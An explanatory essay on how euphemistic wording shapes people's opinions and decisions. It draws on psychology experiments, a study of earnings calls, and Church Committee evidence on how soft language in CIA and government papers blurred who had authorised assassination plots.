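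| Label | Ranked last |
|---|---|
| None | 26.6% |
| "A disability" | 33.4% |
| A named disability, such as blindness | 34.7% |
| "Special needs" | 40.4% |

The difference between "special needs" and "a disability" is fairly clear, but the difference between "special needs" and a named disability is less certain, because it meets the usual threshold for statistical significance only on a one-sided test, which assumes in advance that any effect will go in the predicted direction. Participants with a personal connection to disability, such as relatives and friends of disabled people, treated all three labels about the same.

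People's free associations support the same conclusion. Among participants with no personal connection to disability, 54% of the positive, negative or neutral associations with "special needs" were negative, compared with 45% for "disability". People evidently dislike the phrase "special needs" itself, as the emotional explanation predicts for a euphemism that has stopped working.

"Special needs" also made participants think more of conditions such as intellectual disability and autism, and less of physical disabilities, blindness or deafness. Someone choosing a roommate may therefore have pictured a person who would need more help than "a disability" would have suggested. Vague wording usually benefits the person who chose it because readers imagine something mild, but they can also imagine something they like less.

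"Special needs" raised fewer unanswered questions than "disability" in Gernsbacher and colleagues' figures, although they write that it raised more. Requests for more information made up 11% of one group of associations with "special needs" and 18% of the same group for "disability". Participants seem to have thought they knew what "special needs" meant.

*A diachronic evaluation of gender asymmetry in euphemism* (2021) explains that once a euphemism becomes conventional, it may turn taboo through its association with a taboo topic, and speakers then replace it with a new one. Pinker calls this process the "euphemism treadmill". English speakers, for example, have gone from "latrine" to "water closet" to "toilet" to "bathroom". But some euphemisms last, such as "sleep with", which people have used to mean "have sex with" since the tenth century.

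A euphemism can also fail when the effort to make something sound nice is too obvious. Gernsbacher and colleagues quote the suggestion that such an effort draws attention to how bad the speaker thinks the thing is. They mention "handi-capable", which style guides consider condescending, and "downsizing", which can offend the people who lose their jobs. But the readers in the French study were lenient towards the company that "invited" its employees to leave, even though the euphemism was obvious.

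### When nobody notices it

The treadmill suggests that euphemisms weaken with use, but familiarity might also protect them, because people stop noticing common phrases. Communication researchers tested both possibilities on expressions such as "use the bathroom". They first compared how familiar and how polite people found various euphemisms. They then had people read a story in which someone urinated and write down everything they remembered. Of those who read the blunt word "urinate", 87% recalled the event. Overall, the results supported the idea that familiarity camouflages euphemisms and contradicted the idea that familiar euphemisms become contaminated.

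Other research on memory suggests why readers might not notice a soft phrase. Jay, Caldwell-Harris and King (2008), in *Recalling taboo and nontaboo words*, found that thinking about a word's meaning improves memory less for taboo and emotional words than for neutral ones. People tend to remember "killed" even if they don't think about its meaning, but they may need to think about "neutralised" to remember it.

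The two findings are compatible, because "special needs" describes people, many of whom object to it publicly, while hardly anyone campaigns against "use the bathroom". Euphemisms for harmful acts could follow either pattern. Newspaper readers who have seen "collateral damage" printed beside photographs of dead civilians may find the phrase worse than a plain report, while a staff officer who types it every week may hardly notice it. Neither experiment tested euphemisms for harmful acts, so this is a guess.

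### Do careful thinking and expertise protect people?

Gorodnicheva and colleagues expected people who enjoy thinking hard to be less swayed by soft wording, partly because Smith and Levin (1996) had found that the framing of a problem affected only people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. So they gave their 38 participants a questionnaire that measures "need for cognition", or how much a person enjoys such thinking.

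Enjoying hard thought made no detectable difference to how much the euphemisms affected people. The correlation between people's scores for this trait and the effect of the euphemisms on their ratings was only 0.05, and the brain responses showed no significant link either. The researchers suggest that people judged the stories quickly, as they read, and reasoned about them afterwards, if at all. However, a sample this small can reliably detect only a fairly strong relationship, so the trait may still offer modest protection. People who enjoy hard thought also may not have done much of it here, because rating 120 very short stories in a row gave them little reason to.

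Professional training looks more promising at first. *The impact of legal expertise on moral decision-making biases* (Baez, Patiño-Sáenz and colleagues, 2020) compared 45 criminal judges, 60 criminal attorneys and 64 people with no legal training. All of them read about someone who harmed another person, deliberately or by accident. Half read gruesome descriptions of the harm, and the other half read plain ones.

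People without legal training judged the acts morally worse when the description was gruesome, while judges and attorneys gave similar ratings whichever version they read. The researchers also recorded heartbeats in a smaller group. In that group, a measure of emotional arousal predicted the moral ratings of untrained people who read the gruesome versions, but not those of judges or attorneys. This fits the idea that harsh words influence people by upsetting them, and that lawyers are harder to upset.

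The lawyers' protection was narrow, because wording didn't affect anyone's opinion of how much punishment the person deserved or how severe the harm was. The lawyers also shared everyone else's bias in thinking that deliberate harm did more damage than accidental harm, although the range of injuries was the same.

The source of the protection is also unclear. Years of experience in criminal law did not affect the judges' or attorneys' ratings. Baez and colleagues credit legal knowledge and the professional role, but they didn't measure how often the participants saw gruesome evidence at work, and some may simply have got used to it.

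If so, the result is not very reassuring about euphemism. A judge who has seen hundreds of autopsy photographs may stay calm when a prosecutor describes a wound in horrible detail, but that is a different skill from becoming suspicious when a witness says the suspect was "subdued". Somebody used to violence might even find the softer wording easier to accept.

Knowledge of the subject should help more when the soft wording hides a fact. An engineer who knows that "energetic disassembly" means an explosion won't picture a machine simply coming apart. But experts also see their field's euphemisms more often than other people do, so they may be the least likely to notice them. To find out which effect is stronger, researchers would have to give experts soft and plain descriptions of harm in their own field. Baez and colleagues tested only plain and gruesome descriptions.

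## Does softer wording change what people choose and do?

Softer wording can change what people choose and do, but the evidence for this is thinner than the evidence that it changes opinions. Someone who thinks a bribe is less serious because a company called it a "commission" has formed an opinion but not yet acted on it. A few researchers have also studied decisions, such as whether to hurt someone or which medical treatment to have. In most of these studies, people made different choices when the wording was softer. However, the clearest experiments used imaginary choices, and in the largest study of real choices, nobody controlled the wording.

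### When somebody else gets hurt

The experiment Bandura cites, by Diener and colleagues (1975), measured what people did to another person. The researchers varied several conditions, including whether they called the aggression a game. Bandura describes the effect as people behaving "much more cruelly" but gives no figure. MyEducator's *Ethics and Social Psychology* quotes his sentence in full.

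Besides softening the description, the word "game" implies that rough treatment is within the rules and that the other person has agreed to play, so participants may not have thought they were assaulting anyone. They may also have taken the label as permission, since it came from the researchers in charge. If the comparison was with the word "aggression", part of the difference may come from that harsher label, as with the pairs that Walker and colleagues used. Even so, the experiment is unusual in measuring what people did instead of what they said they would do.

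Eating meat is a more ordinary choice, and it harms animals rather than the person choosing. *Meat eaters by dissociation* (Kunst and Hohle, 2016) tested the idea that people who enjoy meat but dislike hurting animals cope by mentally separating meat from the harm to animals, and that words help them do this.

In one experiment, 292 Americans read a sentence about the 30.2 million cows that died for American food production in a single year. The verb was "harvested" for some participants and "slaughtered" or "killed" for others. According to the University of Oslo's *The meat paradox*, "harvest" traditionally referred to plants but is increasingly replacing other words in the United States. Participants who read "harvested" said the verb reminded them less that the animals had lost their lives, but they reported feeling just as sorry for them.

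Average empathy was about the same whichever verb people read, but Kunst and Hohle report that "harvested" reduced it indirectly. People who read "harvested" thought less about the animals' deaths, and people who thought less about the deaths felt less sorry. Multiplying the strength of these two links gives a negative effect. If the word did lower empathy this way, it must also have raised empathy by about as much in some other way, perhaps by striking some readers as callous. But the word may not have lowered empathy at all, since people who care little about cows may report thinking less about their deaths whichever verb they read.

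The researchers didn't ask these participants whether they would eat beef. Leiden Psychology Blog's *Meet the meat you eat* nonetheless links the word "harvesting" with "increased eating of meat", which the experiment could not have shown.

Another experiment did ask about eating. Its 190 participants, nearly all of them meat eaters, read a restaurant menu as if they were customers, but they didn't order or eat anything. Some menus listed dishes made with "beef" and "pork", and the others called the same ingredients "cow" and "pig". People who read the animal names felt more empathy and disgust and were less willing to eat the dishes. The drop in willingness was about half a standard deviation, which psychologists usually consider medium-sized. This group also said they would be more likely to choose a vegetarian dish if the restaurant offered one, but this difference fell just short of statistical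 significance.

The milder word was also the ordinary one for a menu. Diners don't expect to find "cow" there, and some may have been put off by the strangeness of the word or by doubts about the restaurant. A third menu with odd but harmless names for the food could have tested this.

The menu had its strongest effect on people who said they generally tried not to think of meat as coming from animals. The word "beef" probably helps them avoid thinking about the animal rather than confusing them about what they are eating. The officials Bandura describes as avoiding obvious questions may use soft words in a similar way, although choosing a meal is very different from authorising a raid.

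Kunst and Hohle also found that a photograph of a living lamb in an advertisement for lamb chops made people less willing to eat the chops. FORRT's *Meat eaters by dissociation*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one replication of their work, by Earle and colleagues (2019). The replication succeeded, but it tested pictures of animals and meat, so it doesn't show whether the results for words would replicate.

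### When the person choosing could get hurt

A study of treatment choices suggests that a name can influence people's decisions even when they would suffer from their own mistakes and so have good reason to look past the wording.

In ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), abnormal cells in a milk duct of the breast have not spread into the surrounding tissue. Doctors diagnose it in more than 50,000 American women a year, according to Institut National du Cancer's *Impact of ductal carcinoma in situ terminology on patient treatment preferences*. They treat it by removing either the affected tissue or the whole breast, often adding radiation therapy.

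The ASCO Post's *Description of Ductal Carcinoma In Situ Affects Reported Treatment Preferences* describes a survey of 394 healthy women by Zehra Omer and colleagues (2013). The women considered scenarios involving a diagnosis of DCIS and chose between surgery, medication and active surveillance, in which doctors monitor the condition and treat it only if it gets worse. The scenarios differed only in the name given to the condition, with the same treatment options and outcomes, such as the chance of developing invasive cancer.

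| Name of the condition | Surgery | Medication | Active surveillance |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Noninvasive breast cancer" | 47% | 20% | 33% |
| "Breast lesion" | 34% | 18% | 48% |
| "Abnormal cells" | 31% | 21% | 48% |

The share of women choosing surgery fell by 13 to 16 percentage points when the description left out the word "cancer", and the share choosing surveillance rose by almost the same amount. The women had the same information about outcomes whichever name they read, so a missing fact can't easily explain the change. Elissa Ozanne, one of the researchers, refers to the "strong connotation" of "cancer" in Newsday's *Terms docs use can influence patients cancer choices*.

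None of the women had DCIS, though, and 2 Minute Medicine suggests that the diagnosis might have influenced them more if they had. The influence could also be weaker for a real patient, since she can question her doctor and take time over the decision. The participants were unusually well educated, well insured and comfortable with numbers, so other women might respond differently.

### When the milder word leads to a better choice

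Calling DCIS "cancer" can mislead patients, although a harsh word such as "bribe" is probably more accurate than a euphemism. To many people, "cancer" means a disease that will spread and kill them unless doctors act quickly, but studies suggest that low-grade DCIS takes between 5 and 40 years to progress, if it progresses at all. A woman of 75 who hears "cancer" may therefore have an operation and weeks of radiation for a condition that would never have harmed her. Hearing "abnormal cells" might lead her to choose surveillance instead, which may spare her unnecessary treatment.

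An alarming name for a condition can be technically defensible and still mislead people. To tell whether a name misleads, one has to compare what people believe after hearing it with what is true of the condition, because how gentle it sounds is a poor guide. A softer name such as "abnormal cells" could also mislead, because it covers changes that need no attention. A woman who thinks hers are of that kind may skip her next scan.

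The survey can't show which name produced better choices, because no single option suits everyone with the condition. A woman might reasonably prefer surgery now to decades of scans and worry.

One result counts somewhat against the idea that women chose surgery out of panic. Women who were good with numbers had 1.6 to 2.1 times the odds of choosing it compared with other women, depending on which of the three names was used. If they understood the figures for invasive cancer and death best, surgery may have been a sensible response. They may also have disliked leaving any risk alone, in which case their skill with numbers wouldn't make their choice a better one.

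Omer and colleagues say that doctors who call DCIS "cancer" must take particular care to explain how it differs from invasive cancer. They do not conclude that doctors should stop using the word. A doctor who says "abnormal cells" should presumably take the same care to explain why the cells need watching.

A milder word can also lead people to a choice that others approve of without making them better informed. Kunst and Hohle cite research by Hardisty, Johnson and Weber (2010) on airline tickets that included a carbon fee. People were more willing to choose the more expensive ticket when the fee was called an "offset" than when it was called a "tax". Environmentalists might welcome that, but "offset" implies that the money cancels out the flight's emissions, and a passenger might pay the fee wrongly believing this. The case for a milder name is stronger with DCIS, because "cancer" can exaggerate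 the danger and a milder name may bring a patient's beliefs closer to the facts.

### Investors with money at stake

In November 2018, General Motors announced that it would "unallocate" some of its car plants, meaning shut them, and newspapers ridiculed the word. Most corporate euphemisms are more familiar and cause less fuss. *Stiff Business Headwinds and Uncharted Economic Waters* (Suslava, 2021) examined whether such euphemisms affect investors, who can lose money if they misjudge how a company is doing.

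She studied 78,115 earnings calls held by 3,183 American companies from 2002 to 2016. On these calls, managers explain their company's latest results and take questions from financial analysts. She compiled a list of euphemisms from published dictionaries and 100 transcripts, and had 12 investment professionals check the phrases she had added herself. Software then counted the phrases in context, so that "soft demand" counted but "soft drinks" didn't. The average call contained two or three euphemisms. "Headwinds" appeared in 17% of calls and "have an issue" in 25%.

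If investors understood these phrases perfectly, share prices would adjust as soon as managers used them. Prices did react at once, so investors evidently recognised the phrases as bad news. In the three days around the call, shares in companies that used the most euphemisms returned about 0.9 percentage points less than shares in those that used the fewest, after Suslava accounted for the earnings news, the general tone of the call and other differences.

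But over roughly the next three months, the heavy users' shares returned another 0.7 percentage points less. Suslava concludes that investors underestimated the bad news at first and took months to correct the mistake. Her figure of 7.6% for the later difference is a share of the typical return over the period, not a loss in the shares' value. In an earlier version of the paper, *Stiff Business Headwinds and Unchartered Economic Waters*, she calculated that buying shares in companies that used few euphemisms and betting against the heavy users would have earned abnormal returns of 0.93 to 1.14 percentage points a quarter.

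The delay was longest for calls on busy days, when as many as 270 companies might report, and it disappeared on quiet ones. This fits her explanation to Ray, in *Taking a Red Pencil to Corporate Speak*, that investors can put a number straight into a model but need time to work out what a vague phrase means. An investor who hears "headwinds", for example, learns that something is wrong but not how much money the company will lose.

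These results come from records of real calls, so they can't establish that the words caused the delay. Managers may reach for euphemisms when they know of problems they haven't disclosed. The shares would then fall later as the problems came out, even if the managers had used plain words for everything else. Suslava cites an experiment by Riley and colleagues (2014) that makes her explanation more plausible. In it, investors were more optimistic when they read about poor performance in less direct terms.

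She also argues that managers use euphemisms strategically and analysts don't, because only the managers' euphemisms were followed by significantly lower returns. In the question-and-answer part of the calls, the later difference in returns was 0.5 of a point for managers' euphemisms and almost nothing for analysts'. But the analysts' figure has a margin of error of nearly a point either way, so the true difference could be as large for them as for the managers.

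Among companies that had missed their earnings targets, euphemisms were associated with a slightly milder market reaction on the day, by about 0.15 of a point. Suslava found no significant sign that these companies' shares fell further over the following months, as they should have if the soft wording had only delayed the bad reaction.

Companies may also have changed their vocabulary since 2016. Suslava told Ray that companies read this kind of research and respond to it, so an investor who memorised her list might miss the phrases managers use now.

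### How close are these choices to approving a plan?

When a minister decides whether to approve a raid, the decision is real, and other people suffer if he gets it wrong. The table compares the studies by whether participants made a real decision and whether other people would suffer from a wrong one.

| Decision | Who would bear the harm | Was the choice real? | Difference with softer wording |
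|---|---|---|---|
| How aggressively to treat another person | The other person | Yes, in a laboratory | "Much more" cruelty, according to Bandura |
| Whether to eat dishes on a menu | Animals | No | Willingness higher by about half a standard deviation |
| How to treat DCIS | The person choosing | No | 13 to 16 percentage points fewer chose surgery |
| What price to pay for a share | The investor | Yes | Later returns about 0.7 of a percentage point lower |

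None of these studies gave people a written plan to approve or reject. The experiment by Diener and colleagues comes closest, because participants' behaviour could affect somebody else, but they carried out the act themselves and could see whom they were treating roughly. A minister who approves a bombing sees only a document, and other people carry it out.

The investors' results don't show that soft wording has little effect once a decision has real consequences. The figures in the last column measure different things, and a change in a share price isn't comparable to a change in the number of women who choose surgery. The investors also differed from the other participants in more than their stakes, since many of them interpret corporate language for a living.

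Trading also protects share prices. An investor who realises that "headwinds" means a collapse in sales can sell, which pushes the price towards what she thinks the company is worth, even if most other people on the call have misunderstood. An approval has no similar protection. If the minister alone decides and misreads the plan, an adviser who knows better can change the outcome only by speaking up before the minister signs.

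## How did soft wording in military and intelligence work blur what had been authorised?

Between 1960 and 1965, CIA officers made several plans to kill the Cuban leader Fidel Castro. A United States Senate committee later tried to find out who had approved the plans, but it could trace the approval with confidence only as far as the head of the agency's clandestine operations. The men above him had either died or testified that they had never agreed to a killing, and the surviving papers rarely contained the word "killing".

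The Church Committee, named after its chairman, Senator Frank Church, published its evidence in November 1975. President Gerald Ford had tried to stop publication. According to the National Security Archive (2025), an aide gave him a list of options and he ticked the one "that no report be published".

The Church Committee's *Alleged Assassination Plots Involving Foreign Leaders* (1975) is unusually useful for studying euphemism because it contains both official papers and sworn testimony from people who wrote and read them. The testimony is weakened by the fact that witnesses were describing conversations from up to fifteen years earlier, and many had reason to play down their own part.

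Much of the soft wording came from a doctrine called "plausible denial". The Church Committee's *Covert Action as a Vehicle for Foreign Policy Implementation* explains that the doctrine was originally meant to let the United States deny covert operations to the rest of the world. Officials then extended it inside the government, so that a president could also deny knowing about an operation. If they told him at all, they had to do so indirectly.

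### Briefing Dulles without "bad words"

In 1960, the CIA recruited American gangsters to have Castro killed. Richard Bissell, who ran the agency's clandestine operations, testified that he and Sheffield Edwards, its head of security, briefed the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, and his deputy that September. Bissell said Edwards gave the briefing in "somewhat circumlocutious terms".

Edwards had already described the briefing to the CIA's inspector general, who investigated the plots in 1967. He said he had avoided "bad words" and called the plan "an intelligence operation". He had explained that the channel ran "from A to B to C", where A was a go-between, B a gangster and C a man in Cuba. Dulles nodded, and Edwards took the nod as tacit approval.

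The inspector general thought Dulles had probably understood, and that avoiding certain words had shown everyone how sensitive the plan was. But the only person who had worked on the report and was still at the CIA in 1975 told the senators that avoiding those words would have made Dulles less likely to understand. Edwards had told the FBI in 1961 that Dulles knew nothing about his dealings with the go-between. Bissell insisted that Dulles had known and guessed that Edwards had been protecting him.

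In its *Findings and Conclusions*, the Church Committee judged it likely but not certain that Dulles knew about the plot, partly because he certainly knew about another that Bissell was running at the time, to kill the Congolese leader Patrice Lumumba. The committee also criticised Bissell for failing to brief Dulles in plain language, even if Bissell was right that Dulles had understood.

CIA officers had contacted the gangsters before the briefing. Bissell recalled Edwards saying, or strongly implying, that the plan would go ahead unless Dulles stopped it. In that case, a director who misunderstood the phrase "an intelligence operation" would have let the killing proceed by doing nothing.

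Bissell supposed that Dulles had told Presidents Eisenhower and Kennedy in the same roundabout way, though he admitted that he was guessing. Such an approach would have let each president cancel the operation without having to endorse it explicitly. Andrew Goodpaster, who handled national security business for Eisenhower, found such a conversation "completely unlikely". The committee refused to rely on Bissell's guess, which assumed that Dulles had understood the plot, spoken privately to both presidents, and made himself understood.

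### What the minutes left out

Officials also softened the written record of their meetings. In August 1960, a small group that supervised covert operations discussed Lumumba. According to the minutes, Gordon Gray, Eisenhower's national security adviser, said his "associates" wanted very straightforward action. Gray and the group's secretary, Thomas Parrott, later testified that "associates" meant the president.

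The group then agreed not to rule out "consideration" of any activity that might help in "getting rid of Lumumba". Bissell, who was not at the meeting, told the senators that everyone there would have understood this to include assassination. Gray and Parrott, who were there, both denied that the discussion was about killing anyone. Another participant, John Irwin, had no clear memory of the discussion but thought the wording broad enough to cover assassination. A month later, a CIA scientist took poison to the Congo.

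Robert Johnson, a note-taker at the National Security Council, remembered being shocked that summer to hear Eisenhower say something he took as an order to kill Lumumba. Johnson could not recall the exact words, and thought it quite likely that he had used a euphemism in the minutes or left the remark out. Two of his superiors confirmed that they would have expected the minutes to omit such an order.

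This makes the minutes poor evidence for either side, since they probably wouldn't record such an order even if Eisenhower had given one.

The Church Committee's *Institutionalizing Assassination* describes a CIA project called "Executive Action", which included research into ways of killing foreign leaders. William Harvey, the officer in charge, wrote in his notes "never mention word assassination". In early 1961, Bissell told Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, that the CIA was developing this capability.

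Bundy understood that it included killing. He raised no objection because he believed that nobody would use it without first choosing a target and deciding to act. He did not know that the CIA was already trying to kill Castro, because Bissell had not mentioned it.

By contrast, the official who approved an operation against an Iraqi colonel in 1960 could tell from the request that the colonel might die. The CIA's Near East Division asked what its chief called the "Health Alteration Committee" for approval to "incapacitate" the colonel for at least three months. The division wrote that it did not consciously seek his "permanent removal from the scene", but would not object "should this complication develop". The word "complication" makes his death sound like a medical mishap, but the request still showed that he might die. Bissell's deputy approved the operation, which involved posting the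 colonel a treated handkerchief. The CIA later said that the colonel never received it and that a firing squad in Baghdad had killed him for unrelated reasons.

### Guns for "protection" in the Dominican Republic

At almost every stage, the papers about Rafael Trujillo, the dictator of the Dominican Republic, left out the fact that the Dominican dissidents who wanted American weapons intended to kill him. Senior CIA officers and some State Department officials knew this by January 1961.

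That month, the group that supervised covert operations authorised "limited supplies of small arms and other material" for the dissidents. The State Department memorandum behind this decision did not mention assassination. It referred to "sabotage potential" and included an assurance that nobody expected such a minor measure to topple the government.

In February, Bissell sent Bundy a briefing paper intended for the president. He wrote that the dissidents had a "plan of action" for which they needed arms for 300 men, explosives and remote-control detonators. Arms for 300 men suggest an uprising. Bissell did not explain that the dissidents then favoured killing Trujillo with a remote-controlled bomb.

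When the senators asked him why, Bissell said he couldn't remember. He said the dissidents' intention may have been common knowledge and that he would be very surprised if he had been concealing it. That is possible, but Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, testified that he learned of the plan only shortly before the killing. The committee found no record of any recipient asking what the "plan of action" was or what the explosives were for.

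The description of the weapons' purpose became milder as it moved through the CIA. In March, the agency's station in the Dominican Republic reported that the dissidents wanted five machine guns for an attack on Trujillo at his mistress's apartment. They would use quieter weapons for the "basic job", meaning the killing, and the machine guns to defend themselves if a gunfight broke out. In April, CIA officers asked Bissell for permission to send four machine guns to "a small action group to be used for self protection", and he approved the shipment. That wording was accurate, but it left out that the men would need protection because they would be carrying out an assassination.

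The CIA also wanted the State Department's agreement before handing over the guns. On 2 May, CIA officials drafted a cable that would have released them for the dissidents' "additional protection on their proposed endeavor". The next day, they took the request to Adolf Berle, a State Department official who oversaw planning for the region. Berle wrote in a memorandum that "on cross-examination it developed that the real plan was to assassinate Trujillo". He told them he wanted nothing to do with assassination plots anywhere. One of the CIA officials, who had signed the draft cable the day before, replied that he felt the same way.

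Berle learned the truth by asking people who knew it, which the readers of Bissell's February paper could also have done. But the committee relied only on his memorandum for its account of the conversation, and he may have made his questioning sound more penetrating than it was. The dissidents' intentions were also poorly concealed by then.

There is also no sign that Berle passed on what he had learned when the supervising group met the next day. President Kennedy knew about the plan by early May, as intelligence reports predicting Trujillo's death were circulating widely. The machine guns stayed in the American consulate, but the CIA had already given the dissidents three carbines in April, and at least one reached a man who took part in the killing.

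On 29 May, Kennedy cabled the American representative that the United States could not condone assassination "as a matter of general policy". He added that it would recognise and support the dissidents if they set up a government. The dissidents killed Trujillo the next day. The committee noted that one could read the cable as a moral objection, an attempt to avoid blame, or both.

### Who meant what by "get rid of Castro"?

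Policymakers also used soft wording with the people carrying out their orders. Richard Helms, who succeeded Bissell in February 1962, oversaw a second attempt to poison Castro. He testified that nobody had directly ordered the killing. But the Kennedy administration had pressed the CIA hard to "get rid of Castro" and had set no limits on how, so he believed assassination was within his authority.

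John McCone, who had replaced Dulles as CIA director a few months earlier, gave the opposite account. In a 1967 memorandum, he recalled officials discussing how to "dispose of", "remove" or "knock off" Castro. He wrote that these phrases referred to replacing Cuba's communist government with a democratic one. Several members of Kennedy's administration also denied that they had meant assassination.

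Some of the phrases McCone listed sound violent. "Knock off" is slang for murder, but it can also mean beating a political opponent. The CIA's inspector general noticed that officials might say "disposing of Castro" when they meant removing his government, and "doing something about Castro" when they meant killing him. A reviewer who searched such papers only for mild expressions would therefore miss the ambiguity in violent-sounding phrases, which may describe the less violent plan.

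Neither Helms nor McCone was a neutral witness. Helms needed to explain why he had gone ahead without an order. McCone wrote his memorandum years later, after a newspaper article had alleged that the CIA had tried to kill Castro. Still, McCone's dislike of assassination is fairly well documented. When somebody raised killing Cuban leaders at a meeting in August 1962, he objected strongly, and his assistant later overheard him repeat the objection by telephone.

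The aftermath of that meeting shows that people could misread an objection as well as an instruction. Edward Lansdale, the general coordinating operations against Castro, sent a memorandum asking Harvey to plan for the "liquidation of leaders". Harvey deleted the phrase and complained about the "stupidity" of putting such a thing in writing. According to the committee, Harvey may have been unsure whether McCone opposed assassination itself or only leaving a record of it. Harvey was running the poison plot at the time and did not tell McCone.

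The committee suggested that officials' backgrounds partly explained why they interpreted the language differently. Helms had long experience of covert operations. Bissell, a former academic, thought an assassination would need formal approval. George McManus, an assistant to Helms who had mostly done intelligence and staff work, said it never occurred to him that the administration's strong language might authorise one. But the committee warned against relying too heavily on this explanation, since two Eisenhower officials with no covert experience had understood the talk about Lumumba as permitting or urging his assassination.

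In 1970, President Nixon pressed Helms to keep Salvador Allende from becoming president of Chile as hard as Helms had earlier been pressed to remove Castro, but this time Helms did not take the pressure as permission to kill anybody. He explained that he had already decided against "that business" while he was director. He also testified that the lack of limits on removing Castro did not authorise drastic steps such as a military invasion. The vague instructions evidently left room for assassination, but whether Helms thought they included it seems to have depended on his own views about what was acceptable.

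### What the committee could establish

The committee examined five cases, and its conclusions about presidential authority varied.

| Leader | American involvement | Presidential authority |
|---|---|---|
| Fidel Castro, Cuba | CIA officers planned several attempts to kill him, without success | Not enough evidence that Eisenhower, Kennedy or Johnson authorised them |
| Patrice Lumumba, Congo | CIA officers sent poison but never used it; Congolese enemies killed him | A "reasonable inference" that Eisenhower authorised the plot, but no finding that he did |
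| Rafael Trujillo, Dominican Republic | Officials encouraged and armed the dissidents who killed him | Eisenhower and Kennedy sought his overthrow; Kennedy knew of the dissidents' intention by early May 1961 |
| Ngo Dinh Diem, South Vietnam | Officials encouraged the generals who overthrew him | No president or other official authorised the killing |
| René Schneider, Chile | Officials encouraged dissidents who planned to kidnap him | No president or other official authorised the killing |

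The committee could not tell whether presidents had never approved the plots against Castro or whether plausible denial had hidden their approval. It held the presidents responsible in either case, arguing that they should have known about the plots even if their subordinates had failed to tell them.

The Church Committee accepted that a government might want to hide its operations from foreigners, but it called the use of plausible denial inside the government "absurd". Officials had to tell a president enough, in double talk, for him to understand an operation, while keeping him ignorant enough to deny it. The committee thought this mainly increased the risk of misunderstanding.

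The committee said that subordinates should avoid euphemism and describe their proposals in "clear, precise, and brutally frank language", and that their superiors should insist on it. It also considered motives for euphemism other than deniability. Some officials may have been unable to bring themselves to say what they intended, while others may have assumed, correctly or not, that their superiors did not want to hear it. The committee added that words such as "murder" describe acts that nobody should propose.

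The committee suspected that avoiding the proper name for "dirty business" had made such business more likely. It could not show this, because nobody knows what Dulles would have done if Edwards had said "we have hired gangsters to kill Castro". Dulles had authorised the plot against Lumumba, so he might well have approved this one too. McCone probably would not have approved, but nobody told him about the plot, even in soft terms, while it was under way.

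Saying nothing did at least as much damage as euphemism. Harvey testified that he did not tell McCone about the gangsters in April 1962 because the plan had not advanced far enough, or in August because Harvey had by then decided to end it. Plainer language would not have helped McCone unless someone had been required to inform him.

### Was the ambiguity deliberate?

A rival reading is that people on both sides understood each other and wanted the wording to be vague. Superiors could get rid of a troublesome foreign leader without giving an order, and their subordinates could claim to have had one. Senator Charles Mathias put a version of this to Helms, recalling that King Henry II asked who would rid him of Thomas Becket and left his knights to infer what he wanted. Helms agreed that people might take such a remark as presidential authority. He said that CIA officers felt it was their job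 to keep such things out of the Oval Office.

Some superiors were incurious. In May 1961, Robert Kennedy, the attorney general, received papers about the CIA's dealings with a gangster, which referred to "dirty business" and "clandestine efforts" against Castro. The committee found no evidence that he asked what this meant. A year later, CIA officials told him that the agency had tried to kill Castro. According to them, he was annoyed that nobody had consulted him but did not forbid further attempts. The CIA had no written ban on assassination until Helms, by then its director, issued one in 1972. The committee warned that policymakers might deliberately give vague instructions to escape responsibility.

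But subordinates also gave their superiors false denials, not just hints. When CIA officials briefed Robert Kennedy in 1962, they told him that the plot with the gangsters was over, although Harvey had recently revived it. Helms later assured Rusk that a Cuban agent had not been involved in an assassination effort, then admitted to the senators that this was untrue. A false denial doesn't give a superior any hint that he could approve by staying silent.

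It is also hard to believe that the administration wanted vagueness about every operation in Cuba. The officials supervising these operations demanded information about each proposal in "nauseating detail", a phrase the committee quotes. Perhaps they wanted to know everything except this. However, the evidence that CIA officers believed their superiors preferred not to know is much stronger than the evidence that the superiors had this preference. Bissell's belief rested partly on his impression that Dulles liked that sort of language.

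### A "fair chance" of success

Soft wording can also obscure how likely a plan is to fail. In February 1961, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, reviewed a CIA plan to land Cuban exiles in Cuba and wrote that it had a "fair chance" of ultimate success. Peter Wyden, in his history *Bay of Pigs* (1979), traced the phrase to Brigadier General David Gray, who had led the review. Gray's team had put the chance of success at about 30 percent and, he told Wyden, had expected readers to take "a fair chance" to mean "not too good".

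The phrase was a poor substitute for the number, because many people would also call a 60 per cent chance fair. In April, about 1,400 exiles landed at the Bay of Pigs, and Castro's forces captured most of them within days.

The two words alone do not explain the defeat. The Chiefs also warned that success would depend on a popular uprising or reinforcements, so a careful reader had other grounds for doubt. Their estimate was also for a landing near the town of Trinidad, and Kennedy had the CIA change the plan before the invasion. No one knows whether he would have cancelled the invasion if he had seen "30 per cent".

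### What the CIA told the Justice Department

Experiments on "torture" and "enhanced interrogation" test how the labels affect members of the public. The government lawyers who approved the CIA's methods in August 2002 had much more information. The CIA described each technique to them, including the waterboard, on which interrogators poured water over a cloth covering a prisoner's face. The lawyers' memorandum acknowledged that this would make the prisoner feel he was drowning, so they could hardly have mistaken it for ordinary questioning.

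Justice Department lawyers relied on the CIA's assurance that interrogators would not repeat the techniques to any substantial extent. The CIA's own inspector general found that in August 2002 interrogators used the waterboard at least 83 times on their first prisoner, Abu Zubaydah. The Senate Intelligence Committee's 2014 report on the programme quotes agency records that he once became "completely unresponsive", with bubbles rising through his open mouth. The report concluded that the CIA had repeatedly given the Justice Department inaccurate information and that the interrogations were far harsher than the agency had told policymakers and others.

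The CIA admitted some mistakes but denied that it had systematically misled anyone, and the Intelligence Committee's Republican minority criticised the report. Senate staff had worked mainly from the agency's documents and had not interviewed the officers involved. Even so, the number of applications is hard to reconcile with the assurance. The lawyers had warned that their advice held only if the facts matched the CIA's description. Replacing "enhanced interrogation" with plain words would not have revealed the problem, because the description of the waterboard was already fairly plain.

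### When insiders know what the words mean

Nazi officials used soft wording even among people who knew what it meant. In *Eichmann in Jerusalem* (1963), the political theorist Hannah Arendt describes the "language rules" under which they wrote "special treatment", "evacuation" or "resettlement" when they meant murdering people or deporting them to be murdered. These terms helped deceive victims and outsiders. But Arendt argues that the officials knew what they were doing, and that the terms stopped them from connecting it with what they had always known as murder.

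Adolf Eichmann, who organised the deportation of Jews to the death camps, gave some support for this at his trial. He testified that the officials who met at Wannsee in January 1942 to coordinate the genocide had talked openly about killing, but the minutes he prepared refer to "evacuation to the East". Like the American minutes about Lumumba, these minutes are milder than what was said, at least according to a man who was there.

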